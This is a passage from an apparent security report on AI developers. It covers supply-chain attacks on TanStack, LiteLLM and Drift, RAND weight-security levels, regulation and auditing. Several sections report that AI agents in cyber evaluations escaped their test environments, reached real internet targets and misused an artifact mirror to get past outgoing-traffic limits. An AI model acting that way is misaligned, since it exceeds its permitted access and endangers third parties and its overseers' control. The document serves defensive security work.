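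Laboratories have since strengthened both isolation and monitoring. Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations on 23 July, and Nolan (2026) reports that it also paused training of unreleased models for several weeks. ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* describes planned changes to containment and monitoring, along with new rules for outside testers. Anthropic also moved 150 product engineers to work mainly on security. OpenAI's changes since July also cover both isolation and monitoring.

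Anthropic thinks clearer instructions about which systems were part of the test would probably have kept Claude off the internet. Such instructions are worth writing, but they cannot replace a firewall. The models were told they had no internet access, which made real targets look like part of the exercise.

In a later assessment of the incidents, Anthropic put more weight on the models themselves. It said its checks before release had not revealed misalignment this severe. It has added tests for such behaviour, including a deliberately misconfigured hacking task with no solution inside the permitted systems. A model passes only by giving up, and it is useful to know whether an agent will do that before giving it credentials. Anthropic says finding the most worrying behaviour before release is still difficult.

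## How far do the controls reach into suppliers and cloud providers?

A developer can directly apply the four controls only to systems it administers. For other systems, it relies on the supplier's controls and the records the supplier agrees to share. In four attacks in 2025 and 2026, intruders reached their victims through a trusted supplier.

### Who holds what in the cloud

Cloud providers divide security work with their customers under what they call the shared responsibility model. The provider protects the buildings, the hardware and the software that keeps customers apart, while the customer protects its own accounts, settings and data. Responsibility for the rest depends on what the customer rents. On a rented GPU cluster, the customer runs its own operating systems. With a managed AI service, the customer supplies data or a model and the provider runs the machines. With an API (application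 programming interface), the customer only sends requests to a model that the provider hosts.

The table shows a typical division, though contracts differ.

| | Rented GPU cluster | Managed AI service | Model reached through an API |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity records | Customer, for logins to its machines; provider, for the cloud account | Provider, under permissions the customer sets | Provider, for the keys; customer, for which of its programs has which key |
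| Logs | Customer, for programs and the scheduler; provider, for hardware and its own staff | Provider, which passes some on | Provider; the customer can log its own requests and the replies |
| Network rules | Customer, between its machines; provider, for the network underneath | Provider; the customer can often restrict who connects | Provider; the customer controls only its own outgoing traffic |
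| Host sensors | Customer, in its operating systems; provider, beneath them | Provider | Provider |

In the earlier logging example, an investigator used the host's and scheduler's records to trace a checkpoint read to a researcher. With a managed service, the provider holds those records, so the customer could probably trace the read only to the token. Providers can also charge for records, as Microsoft did for the mail logs that exposed Storm-0558. A managed service may still suit a small company, because a large provider can afford far more security staff.

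### TanStack and OpenAI's signing certificates

Developers also depend on software that they download and run on their own machines. TanStack, for example, is a set of open-source libraries for building web applications, which programmers install from npm, the public registry for JavaScript packages. Linsley's *Postmortem* (2026) reports that on 11 May 2026 an attacker published 84 malicious versions of 42 TanStack packages in six minutes. The attacker ran their own code in the project's automated build system and copied a short-lived identity token from its memory, without stealing a publishing password. The packages therefore arrived "under a trusted identity", as Tenable's *CVE-2026-45321* (2026) puts it.

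A researcher at the security company StepSecurity noticed the malicious versions within 20 minutes, but the malware reached two OpenAI employees' devices, either before then or soon afterwards. OpenAI's *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026) reports that the malware took a limited number of credentials from internal code repositories that the two employees could access. OpenAI found no evidence that the attacker had used those credentials, altered its software, or reached user data or production systems. OpenAI did not explain what had alerted it to the activity.

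OpenAI isolated the devices, ended the employees' sessions and replaced all credentials in the affected repositories. The repositories also contained the certificates OpenAI uses to sign its macOS, Windows, iOS and Android apps. Anyone with a stolen certificate could make a fake ChatGPT app that appeared to come from OpenAI, so the company replaced the certificates too. Mac users had until 12 June to update, because OpenAI planned to revoke the old certificate that day and macOS would then block new downloads and launches of apps signed with it. Until then, OpenAI arranged for Apple's automatic security check to reject any new app signed with the old certificate.

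Keeping the signing keys in hardware security modules instead of code repositories would probably have spared OpenAI most of this work.

### LiteLLM in March

LiteLLM is an open-source library that connects programs to AI models from many companies, so machines that run it often hold keys to several AI services. The company that makes it, also called LiteLLM, checked its code with the security scanner Trivy, which attackers compromised in March 2026. According to Dholakia and Jaff (2026), in *Security Townhall Updates*, this gave the attackers control of LiteLLM's releases because the build system fetched Trivy without specifying a version, ran it in the same environment as every other step, and kept long-lived publishing passwords in that environment.

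The attackers used those passwords on 24 March to upload two malicious versions to PyPI, the public registry for Python packages. The code searched each machine for cloud credentials, Kubernetes tokens, database passwords and other secrets. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) says the packages were available for about 40 minutes, but NHS Digital's *LiteLLM PyPI Package Compromise* says they were quarantined at 13:38 UTC, almost three hours after the first upload. LiteLLM told anyone who had installed the library before 16:00 to check their systems. The longest of these periods is the safest guide for users deciding whether to replace their keys.

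In August, the security company Hudson Rock linked a 153 GB archive of stolen data to 2,488 corporate domains, according to Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (2026). Ofonagoro (2026), in *LiteLLM Supply-Chain Attack Exposed Credentials Across 2,500 Organizations*, says only that the LiteLLM releases "may have exposed" these organisations' credentials, so the number is not a count of break-ins.

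The best-documented victim is Mercor, which recruits experts to produce training data for OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. Mercor confirmed a breach and called itself "one of thousands of companies" affected (Nolan, 2026, *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*). The extortion gang Lapsus$ claimed to have up to four terabytes of Mercor's data, including source code, but Smalley, in *Mercor confirms security incident tied to LiteLLM supply chain attack*, gives the gang's claim as hundreds of gigabytes. Neither figure has been independently confirmed, nor have reports that the data included AI companies' datasets and secret projects.

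TechRepublic's *Meta Pauses Work With Mercor After LiteLLM-Linked Data Breach* (2026) reports that Meta paused its work with Mercor over the possibility that attackers had obtained AI companies' training methods. The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026) adds that OpenAI and Anthropic began investigations and that a class action covers more than 40,000 people. If the attackers obtained the training methods, they did so through a scanner used by a software library that Mercor, a data supplier, relied on. The AI companies administered none of these systems, so their own logs would have contained no record of the attackers logging in or reading files.

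### LiteLLM in October

The second attack began on 27 May, when LiteLLM mistakenly published a configuration file containing the master key to its internal platform for running AI agents. Staff soon removed the file and listed the key for revocation, but nobody revoked it (Wang, 2026, *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release*). On 10 October, 136 days after the leak, an attacker used the key to enter the platform and found a token for GitHub, which hosts LiteLLM's code.

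The agents needed the token only to propose code changes, but it belonged to an owner of LiteLLM's GitHub organisation and had all the owner's permissions. The attacker used it to run jobs that collected more secrets, including the tokens of two engineers.

On 21 October the attacker turned off the protections on the release system and made it build from a repository called Berri-AI/litellm instead of the real one, BerriAI/litellm, which has no hyphen. LiteLLM's rules at the time required one engineer to start a release and another to approve it. The attacker got around this rule by starting the release with one stolen token and approving it with another.

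The malicious version was on PyPI for an hour and 44 minutes. Martin (2026) reports in *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* that users downloaded it about 49,000 times. Automated systems often download the same package repeatedly, so the number of affected organisations is probably much lower, and none had publicly confirmed a breach by 26 October. About four and a half hours after the upload, the attacker was testing stolen Amazon credentials to see which AI models the accounts could use.

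### Salesloft Drift

Like outside evaluators, some suppliers have standing access to a customer's data or models. Salesloft's Drift, an AI chat product for sales teams, could connect to its customers' accounts at Salesforce, where businesses keep customer records. Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025) report in *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* that an attacker used stolen Drift tokens to export large amounts of data from those accounts from at least 8 to 18 August 2025. Larsen, an analyst at Google, told CyberScoop that his team knew of more than 700 organisations that might be affected. Salesloft and Salesforce revoked the tokens on 20 August.

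Multi-factor authentication at those organisations did not help because the attacker never logged in. A connection of this kind works in three steps:

1. An administrator at the customer logs in to Salesforce, with a second proof of identity if the customer requires one, and approves Drift.
2. Salesforce issues Drift an access token, plus a refresh token with which Drift can obtain new access tokens.
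3. Drift presents its access token whenever it needs data, and no person takes part.

The attacker came in at step 3, after the only identity check. Changing the administrator's password might not have cancelled the tokens. GitHub's tokens worked similarly in the October LiteLLM attack. Wang notes that GitHub did not ask for a second proof of identity again, even when the attacker used the owner's token to make sensitive changes.

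The attacker searched the exported Salesforce data for passwords and for keys to other cloud services. Larsen and colleagues think collecting these credentials was the main aim. One supplier's tokens could therefore lead to break-ins at systems that had no connection to Drift.

### What the customer's tools could notice

In all four cases, the victims' systems received a valid credential or a genuine-looking release from a source the victims had already approved. An identity system would accept either. The table lists what the customer could still have detected.

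| Case | What the customer's systems accepted | What was unusual |
|---|---|---|
| TanStack | A package from the project's real publisher | The package collected credentials |
| LiteLLM, March | A package uploaded with the project's real password | It sent data to an address that LiteLLM did not own |
| LiteLLM, October | A package from the project's real release system | The build record named the wrong repository |
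| Drift | Drift's real token | Exports were large and came from unfamiliar addresses |

Default-deny rules on outgoing traffic would have blocked the March upload from a build server, because the destination would not have been on the list of allowed addresses. The same rules are impractical on a programmer's laptop, which has to reach much of the web.

Of the 20 network addresses that Larsen and colleagues published for the Drift attacker, 18 were exit points of Tor, a network that hides where its users are. If Drift's servers used a fixed set of addresses, a rule accepting Drift's token only from those addresses would have blocked the connections from Tor. The customer would have had to set this rule in Salesforce, because the traffic never crossed the customer's network.

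### What the remedies cost

Narrower tokens would have helped most in the October attack. A token that could only propose changes in a few repositories could not have turned off the release protections or run jobs elsewhere. Narrowing tokens mostly takes staff time, because somebody has to work out which permissions each program needs, and the program stops working when its task changes and requires new ones. Customers have less choice about permissions with a product they buy. Drift needed access to some sales records to work, so even a well-chosen token would have exposed those. Keeping passwords out of customer records takes less work and would have denied the attacker much of what they were looking for.

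**Waiting before installing new versions** would have worked against all three package attacks. In both LiteLLM attacks, the malicious versions were gone within six hours, even by the longest estimate, so a one-day delay would have been enough. OpenAI says a package manager setting that refuses versions younger than a chosen age would have prevented the TanStack download. The company was still introducing this setting in stages, and the two affected devices did not have it yet.

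Holding back new package versions also delays security fixes. In August 2026, CISA gave US agencies three days to deal with the Ray flaw. Had the fix been new, an agency that held back every new version for a week would have missed the deadline. Staff therefore need a way to approve urgent fixes by hand. A developer can enforce the delay at its package mirror instead of on every laptop, though OpenAI's agents left their research network through a mirror. Waiting works only if somebody examines the package in the meantime, and it does not protect against malware that stays inactive for longer than the delay.

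LiteLLM's two attacks help show what **isolated build systems** can prevent. After the March attack, the company separated testing, scanning and publishing so a compromised scanner could no longer read publishing passwords. According to IT-Administrator's *LiteLLM*, it also replaced the passwords with short-lived tokens, signed its container images, and let only an account tied to one office laptop publish releases. These changes closed the route used in March but did not stop an attacker with an owner's token. The signature did not help because LiteLLM's own system built the malicious version. The TanStack attack also shows that short-lived publishing tokens are not enough if an intruder can run code where the system creates them.

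The office laptop requirement was the strictest of the new measures, and it slowed releases. LiteLLM suspended it in the week of the attack so that engineers could ship bug fixes more often. Wang notes that the attacker could have removed the requirement anyway with the owner's token, though that would have added another conspicuous entry to the audit log. A developer that wants to keep such a rule should first check that it can publish an urgent fix while following the rule.

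Revoking the leaked key in May would have taken LiteLLM very little effort and prevented the October attack in the form it took. After the attack, the company began revoking every token for its internal systems and suppliers.

**Access to suppliers' logs** mainly helps after an attack has begun. The Drift attacker deleted the export jobs, but Salesforce's logs survived. Larsen and colleagues still told customers to open a Salesforce support case to find out exactly which queries the attacker had run. A contract can require the supplier to send such records continuously, so the customer's own detection tools can examine them. If ten suppliers each sent 10 GB a day, storing and searching the logs would cost $73,000 a year at the $2 per gigabyte assumed earlier. The staff time needed to write detection rules for ten formats would probably cost more. Suppliers may also refuse small customers,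 or withhold records that contain other customers' data.

The contract should also cover how the supplier protects its logs. In the October attack, the intruder used a third engineer's account to delete records of the release process, according to Help Net Security, so LiteLLM had less evidence to share. The experts Gekker and colleagues consulted ranked sharing incident information second in importance among AI security priorities, but only sixth in cost-effectiveness.

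## What do standards and laboratories' own commitments require?

Standards and company commitments call for all four controls, but few of the detailed requirements are binding. EU law requires developers of the most capable models to protect them, and California requires large developers to publish how they do so. Both laws largely let developers choose the controls. The most specific list of controls comes from RAND, which cannot enforce it.

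### RAND's five levels

In *Securing AI Model Weights*, RAND defined five security levels, SL1 to SL5, by the strongest attacker a system should be able to stop. Experts rated the feasibility of 38 ways to steal weights for each class of attacker, from 1 (low) to 5 (high). RAND assigned the defence against each attack to the level of the weakest attackers for whom the attack scored above 1, then adjusted the lists of defences after more discussions with experts.

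Each level includes everything below it. The table shows some of the main additions.

| Level and attacker | Identity | Logging | Segmentation | Detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SL1: amateurs | A second proof of identity | Which account accessed the weights, and when | A commercial firewall | Antivirus software |
| SL2: professionals making moderate or untargeted efforts | Hardware security keys | All sensitive actions, in a store that allows no edits | Weights only on servers, with access only from the internal network | Integrated tools such as XDR, with responders always on call |
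| SL3: criminal syndicates and insiders | Two people approve changes to sensitive code, and nobody has permanent access | Staff review samples of sensitive activity | No less secure programs on machines that hold weights | Automatic anomaly detection and decoys |
| SL4: most standard operations by leading state groups | Strong random passwords and keys | Hardware protection for the logs | Isolated storage with hardware limits on output | Alerts for anomalies across all the monitoring logs |
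| SL5: most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Supervised physical access for everyone | No new measure listed | A completely isolated network | An active search for unknown flaws |

Experts largely agreed on SL1 and SL2, which are mostly ordinary good practice. Even SL2's measures would have caught some of the mistakes in the July 2026 intrusion. It calls for security staff to track what each service can access and frequently remove unnecessary permissions. Hugging Face's dataset workers could read an administrator credential they didn't need.

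SL2 does not cover insiders. An AI agent resembles an insider, so a developer whose agents work near the weights should aim for at least SL3.

At SL3, RAND limits how many people have flexible access to the weights. Up to 100 people may run their own code on the weights with limited output, up to 50 may work with the weights directly on an isolated network, and up to 20 may make copies. Some experts thought the weights could be secure only if the number of people with access fell to the low tens, while others thought this was unnecessary or impractical.

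RAND's suggested output limits can conflict with each other. It gives the example of keeping total output below 1% of the model's size a year, which is 10 GB for a 1 TB model. A server limited to 400 KB an hour meets this target, since it can send only about 3.5 GB a year. But RAND also suggests giving approved researchers 1 GB a month each, with perhaps 50 such accounts. Together they could send 600 GB a year, 60 times the target. An intruder who controlled all 50 accounts would need five months to take a copy of the model compressed to 250 GB. A developer should therefore limit total output as well as the output of each account.

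Some of the experts considered output limits in general extremely useful, while others thought they would not work and would severely harm legitimate use. Anthropic later adopted bandwidth limits, which is some evidence that a commercial service can operate with them, though nobody outside the company knows how strict they are.

RAND also requires two independent layers of security at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. Extra layers add little protection if one administrator account controls them all, so an organisation that claims eight should be able to show that the layers do not share administrators.

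Opinions on SL4 and SL5 ranged from the view that SL3 measures would stop anyone to the view that nothing could seriously hinder a state's top-priority operation. RAND concluded in 2024 that SL5 was not yet possible. RAND says its lists are neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime, so a company's claim to have reached SL3 is a self-assessment unless an outside party has checked it.

RAND has since published two related guides. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues identify 44 ways to steal algorithmic insights and define five levels of protection against them, a framework RAND calls descriptive rather than prescriptive. In the *AI Security Guide and Risk Assessment Tool*, RAND ranks the controls for each stage by how much risk they could reduce, using a weighted count of known threats. A company can use this ranking to decide what to do first, but not to determine which attackers it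 could stop.

### The SL5 draft

The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit founded in March 2025, wants AI laboratories to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029. Its draft by Thiergart and colleagues assumes an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, years of time, a budget of up to $1 billion and knowledge years ahead of published research. The acknowledgements include OpenAI's chief information security officer and Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, but being listed does not imply endorsement, and neither company has to follow the draft.

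Version 0.1, from March 2026, focuses on requirements that take years to meet, such as secure buildings, special hardware and staff vetting. Thiergart and colleagues wrote the controls as additions to SP 800-53, NIST's catalogue of security controls, so that organisations already using the catalogue can see what SL5 adds.

The draft has sections on access control, authentication and the protection of communications, but none on the catalogue's audit and accountability family, which covers logging. Logging can be set up much faster than a secure building, but Thiergart and colleagues say SL5 also needs most controls from existing high-security standards, so a laboratory cannot use this version as a complete checklist.

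Two of the main open questions are whether private companies can vet staff well enough without a government's help and whether anyone can reliably detect malicious material in outside data. The draft requires new data to stay in an isolated staging area until it passes automated checks and human review. People could read only a tiny part of a modern training set, so the screening would depend heavily on automated detection, which Thiergart and colleagues consider inadequate against sophisticated attackers.

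The draft treats misaligned AI models as a kind of insider threat but does not yet contain measures specifically for them. Many of its defences against states would also restrict a model, but after the July 2026 intrusion, the next version should prioritise measures designed for models.

### Government guidance

NIST is developing two sets of voluntary guidance. The first, the Cyber AI Profile, applies its general Cybersecurity Framework to AI. Megas, Cuthill and colleagues (2025) published a preliminary draft, *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)*, on 16 December 2025. It covers securing AI systems, using AI for defence, and stopping attacks that use AI. NIST planned to release a fuller public draft in 2026, but in mid-November the project page, NIST's *Cyber SI Profile*, still listed the status as "Reviewing Comments". The page now uses "Super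 Intelligence" where the draft uses "Artificial Intelligence".

The second is a series of overlays, which select and adapt controls from SP 800-53 for particular uses of AI. NIST (2026) plans five volumes, including one for AI developers and one for AI agents, and intends to finish them in 2027. The overlays could be more useful to engineers than the profile because SP 800-53 describes specific controls. They will still be optional, and organisations can adopt only the parts they want.

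Organisations that need advice sooner can use *Deploying AI Systems Securely*, which the US National Security Agency (NSA), CISA and partner agencies in four other countries published in April 2024. It is for organisations that run AI systems developed by someone else, and it recommends keeping weights in a separate, restricted part of the network and protecting administrators' logins with phishing-resistant methods.

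The table compares the profile and the joint guidance with the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice and California's law on frontier AI.

| Text | Force | Identity | Logging | Segmentation | Detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber AI Profile | Advice, in draft | Manage identities and access | Create logs for monitoring | Protect networks from unauthorised access | Monitor continuously |
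| Joint guidance, 2024 | Advice | Phishing-resistant logins for administrators | Record inputs, outputs and errors | Isolate weight storage | Automatic alerts |
| EU Code, 2025 | Voluntary, but supports a binding law | Multi-factor authentication and regular reviews of access | Register every place that stores weights | Zero trust and limits on output | Endpoint or intrusion detection, with staff to handle alerts |
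| California's SB 53, 2025 | Binding | Developer decides | Developer decides | Developer decides | Developer decides |

The profile's entries are outcomes from the general framework and would fit almost any organisation. The EU Code is much more specific to AI.

### What the law can enforce

The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to ensure "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure. The duty took effect on 2 August 2025, and the Act empowered the European Commission to fine these providers from 2 August 2026. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

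The Code makes the vague term "adequate" more specific. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) explain in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* that a provider can demonstrate compliance by signing the Code, which then requires it to give the EU's AI Office a framework for managing risks. Signatories must set a security goal that covers at least insiders and non-state outside attackers, which is roughly RAND's SL3. They may replace the Code's listed measures with others that achieve the same aims. Meta refused to sign in July 2025, but the Act still applies to it.

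California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a framework that includes how they protect unreleased weights from unauthorised changes or transfers. The law does not set a minimum level of protection. Stelling and colleagues note that a developer can be fined up to $1 million for violating its own framework, though it is unclear what counts as a violation. The risk of a fine gives developers a reason to make fewer and vaguer commitments, which are harder to violate. The maximum fine is also small compared with the reported $78 million cost of training GPT-4.

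New York's RAISE Act, which also regulates frontier developers, takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026).

### What five developers have published

The next table draws on each company's own documents. Anthropic's entries come from its May 2025 ASL-3 announcement and its October 2024 policy. OpenAI's come from its 2024 description of its research infrastructure and the changes it announced after July 2026. The other entries come from Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (September 2025), Amazon's *Frontier Model Safety Framework* (February 2025) and Meta's *Frontier AI Framework* (February 2025). "Silent" means the document names no specific measure.

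| Developer | Identity | Logging | Segmentation | Detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Two people approve access to weights (2025) | Log management, without details (2024) | Limits on outgoing bandwidth (2025) | Decoys for intruders (2024) |
| OpenAI | Several people approve access to weights, for a limited time (2024) | Common monitoring of identity, networks and the control plane (2026) | No internet access for high-risk workloads, apart from a cached web service (2026) | Sensors on host machines and tripwires (2026) |
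| Google DeepMind | Silent | Silent | Silent | Silent |
| Amazon | Identity-based boundaries (2025) | Network-flow and domain-lookup logs (2025) | Isolated private networks and firewalls (2025) | Security monitoring and response (2025) |
| Meta | Access for only a few experts at the highest risk level (2025) | Silent | Silent | Silent |

A company may have a control that it doesn't mention in these documents. Instead of listing measures, Google DeepMind recommends RAND's security levels, from SL2 to SL4 depending on what a model can do. This is a more useful commitment than a list of measures that doesn't specify an attacker, provided someone checks whether the company has reached the level. Meta promises protection against hacking and theft, but at its highest risk level only as far as is technically feasible and commercially practicable, so an outsider would struggle to show that Meta had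 broken that promise.

OpenAI's entries are the most detailed partly because the company had to explain a serious failure. Its 2024 description already included limits on outgoing traffic, but its agents still reached the internet through Artifactory.

Anthropic replaced its policy on 24 February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that the company dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, and would now pause only if it had a significant lead over competitors. Security had been a condition for continuing development, so this change substantially weakened the policy, even if none of the controls in the table changed.

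OpenAI's April 2025 framework requires safeguards before release for models with "High" capability, and also during development for models with "Critical" capability. In *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI named GPT-6 Astra as its first model at the Critical level for cyber capabilities. According to Reuters' *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* (2026), OpenAI had already paused internal work on Astra that did not meet strengthened controls. Controls during development make sense because the July intrusion began in a test of several models, including one that OpenAI had not released.

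### How specific are the promises?

Stelling and colleagues, of the non-profit SaferAI, scored the safety frameworks of 12 companies against 65 weighted criteria taken largely from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They gave quotations and reasons for each of the 780 scores. Anthropic had the highest overall score, 34%, and Cohere the lowest, 8%. The median was 18%.

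Containment measures include security against theft by people and against a model copying itself out. They count towards the risk treatment score, along with safeguards against misuse and evidence that the safeguards work. The median score for risk treatment was 21%. Combining the best score any company achieved on each criterion would give 54%, so criteria that nobody could meet cannot fully explain the low median.

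The scores measure what companies promise in writing, so a company with excellent but secret controls could score badly. Stelling and colleagues also acknowledge that they assessed whether companies had made commitments rather than how good those commitments were, and that scoring involved subjective judgement. The scores predate Anthropic's 2026 policy.

The results on oversight are more worrying than the total scores. Seven of the 12 companies scored zero for involving internal auditors, and the median score for having a senior executive dedicated to risk was also zero. Companies could name such an executive without helping an attacker, so secrecy does not justify leaving this out.

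### Should the details stay secret?

Developers have good reason to keep some security details secret. An intruder who knows the bandwidth limit can copy data slowly enough to stay under it, and one who knows which systems are decoys can avoid them. RAND notes that companies hold security information they cannot responsibly share, and its SL4 measures include designating sensitive details of the weight security system.

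But RAND also warns that one security team's mistaken view could harm people far outside the company. Recent incidents support this concern. Anthropic took about three months to notice its models' first break-in, and OpenAI's staff let a test continue after seeing their agents misuse Artifactory. Both companies had capable security teams, yet their published safeguards would have misled anyone who relied on them.

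These positions conflict only if everyone has to receive the same information. *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (Barrett, Newman and colleagues, 2025) allows companies to leave details such as vulnerabilities out of public documents, especially if auditors or similar bodies can see them. California's law similarly lets developers remove sensitive security details from what they publish, but they must explain what kind of information they removed and keep the full version for five years.

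A developer could publish which attackers it intends to stop, who audited its controls and whether the controls passed, while showing their settings only to the auditor. Without such an audit, outsiders should put little trust in a claim that the model weights are secure.

Auditors' conflicts of interest also need scrutiny. The experts consulted by Gekker and colleagues ranked protocols for auditing AI companies and systems seventh in importance. Three of the paper's authors work for Irregular, which sells such audits, and its staff helped design the interviews and workshop. The paper discloses this and went through independent review. Irregular also ran the test environment from which Anthropic's models reached the internet. A company that tests AI models for a developer should not also audit the network controls around those tests.

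### What an auditor could check

Outside auditors may soon get more access. In September 2026, Anthropic committed to having outside evaluators work inside the company and OpenAI promised to do the same, according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026). The same month, six companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta, signed a White House accord that calls for an external auditor. NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) reports that the accord is voluntary and legally unenforceable. Neither promise guarantees that auditors will examine infrastructure security, but they could test each of the four controls directly:

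- For identity, an auditor can list every person and program able to read the weights, including those able to change permissions, and compare the list with the company's stated limits.
- For logging, the auditor can read a harmless test file in the weights store and check that the entry appears in a log that the store's administrators cannot edit.
- For segmentation, the auditor can attempt connections that the rules forbid and measure how fast data can leave.
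- For detection, the auditor can stage a theft without warning the staff on duty.

Auditing a small random sample of past access can reveal careless routine practice but will probably miss a single theft. Suppose an auditor picks 60 reads of weight files at random and checks each for a valid approval. If 5% of all reads lack approval, the auditor has a 95% chance of finding at least one (1 − 0.95^60). If only one in 1,000 lacks approval, the chance falls to 6%. The auditor should therefore use software to compare every read with the approvals, which is practical because records of weight reads take up little space.

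A staged theft of model weights is the most direct evidence because it tests all four controls together. RAND's SL4 measures include both automated and manual attempts to exfiltrate weights. The developer can fill a 1 TB file with random numbers, label it as a checkpoint and give the auditor an ordinary researcher's account. The auditor then tries to copy the file out and records how much of it leaves before staff stop the transfer. The developer can publish whether it met a limit agreed in advance, such as losing less than 5% of the file, without revealing how its alarms work.
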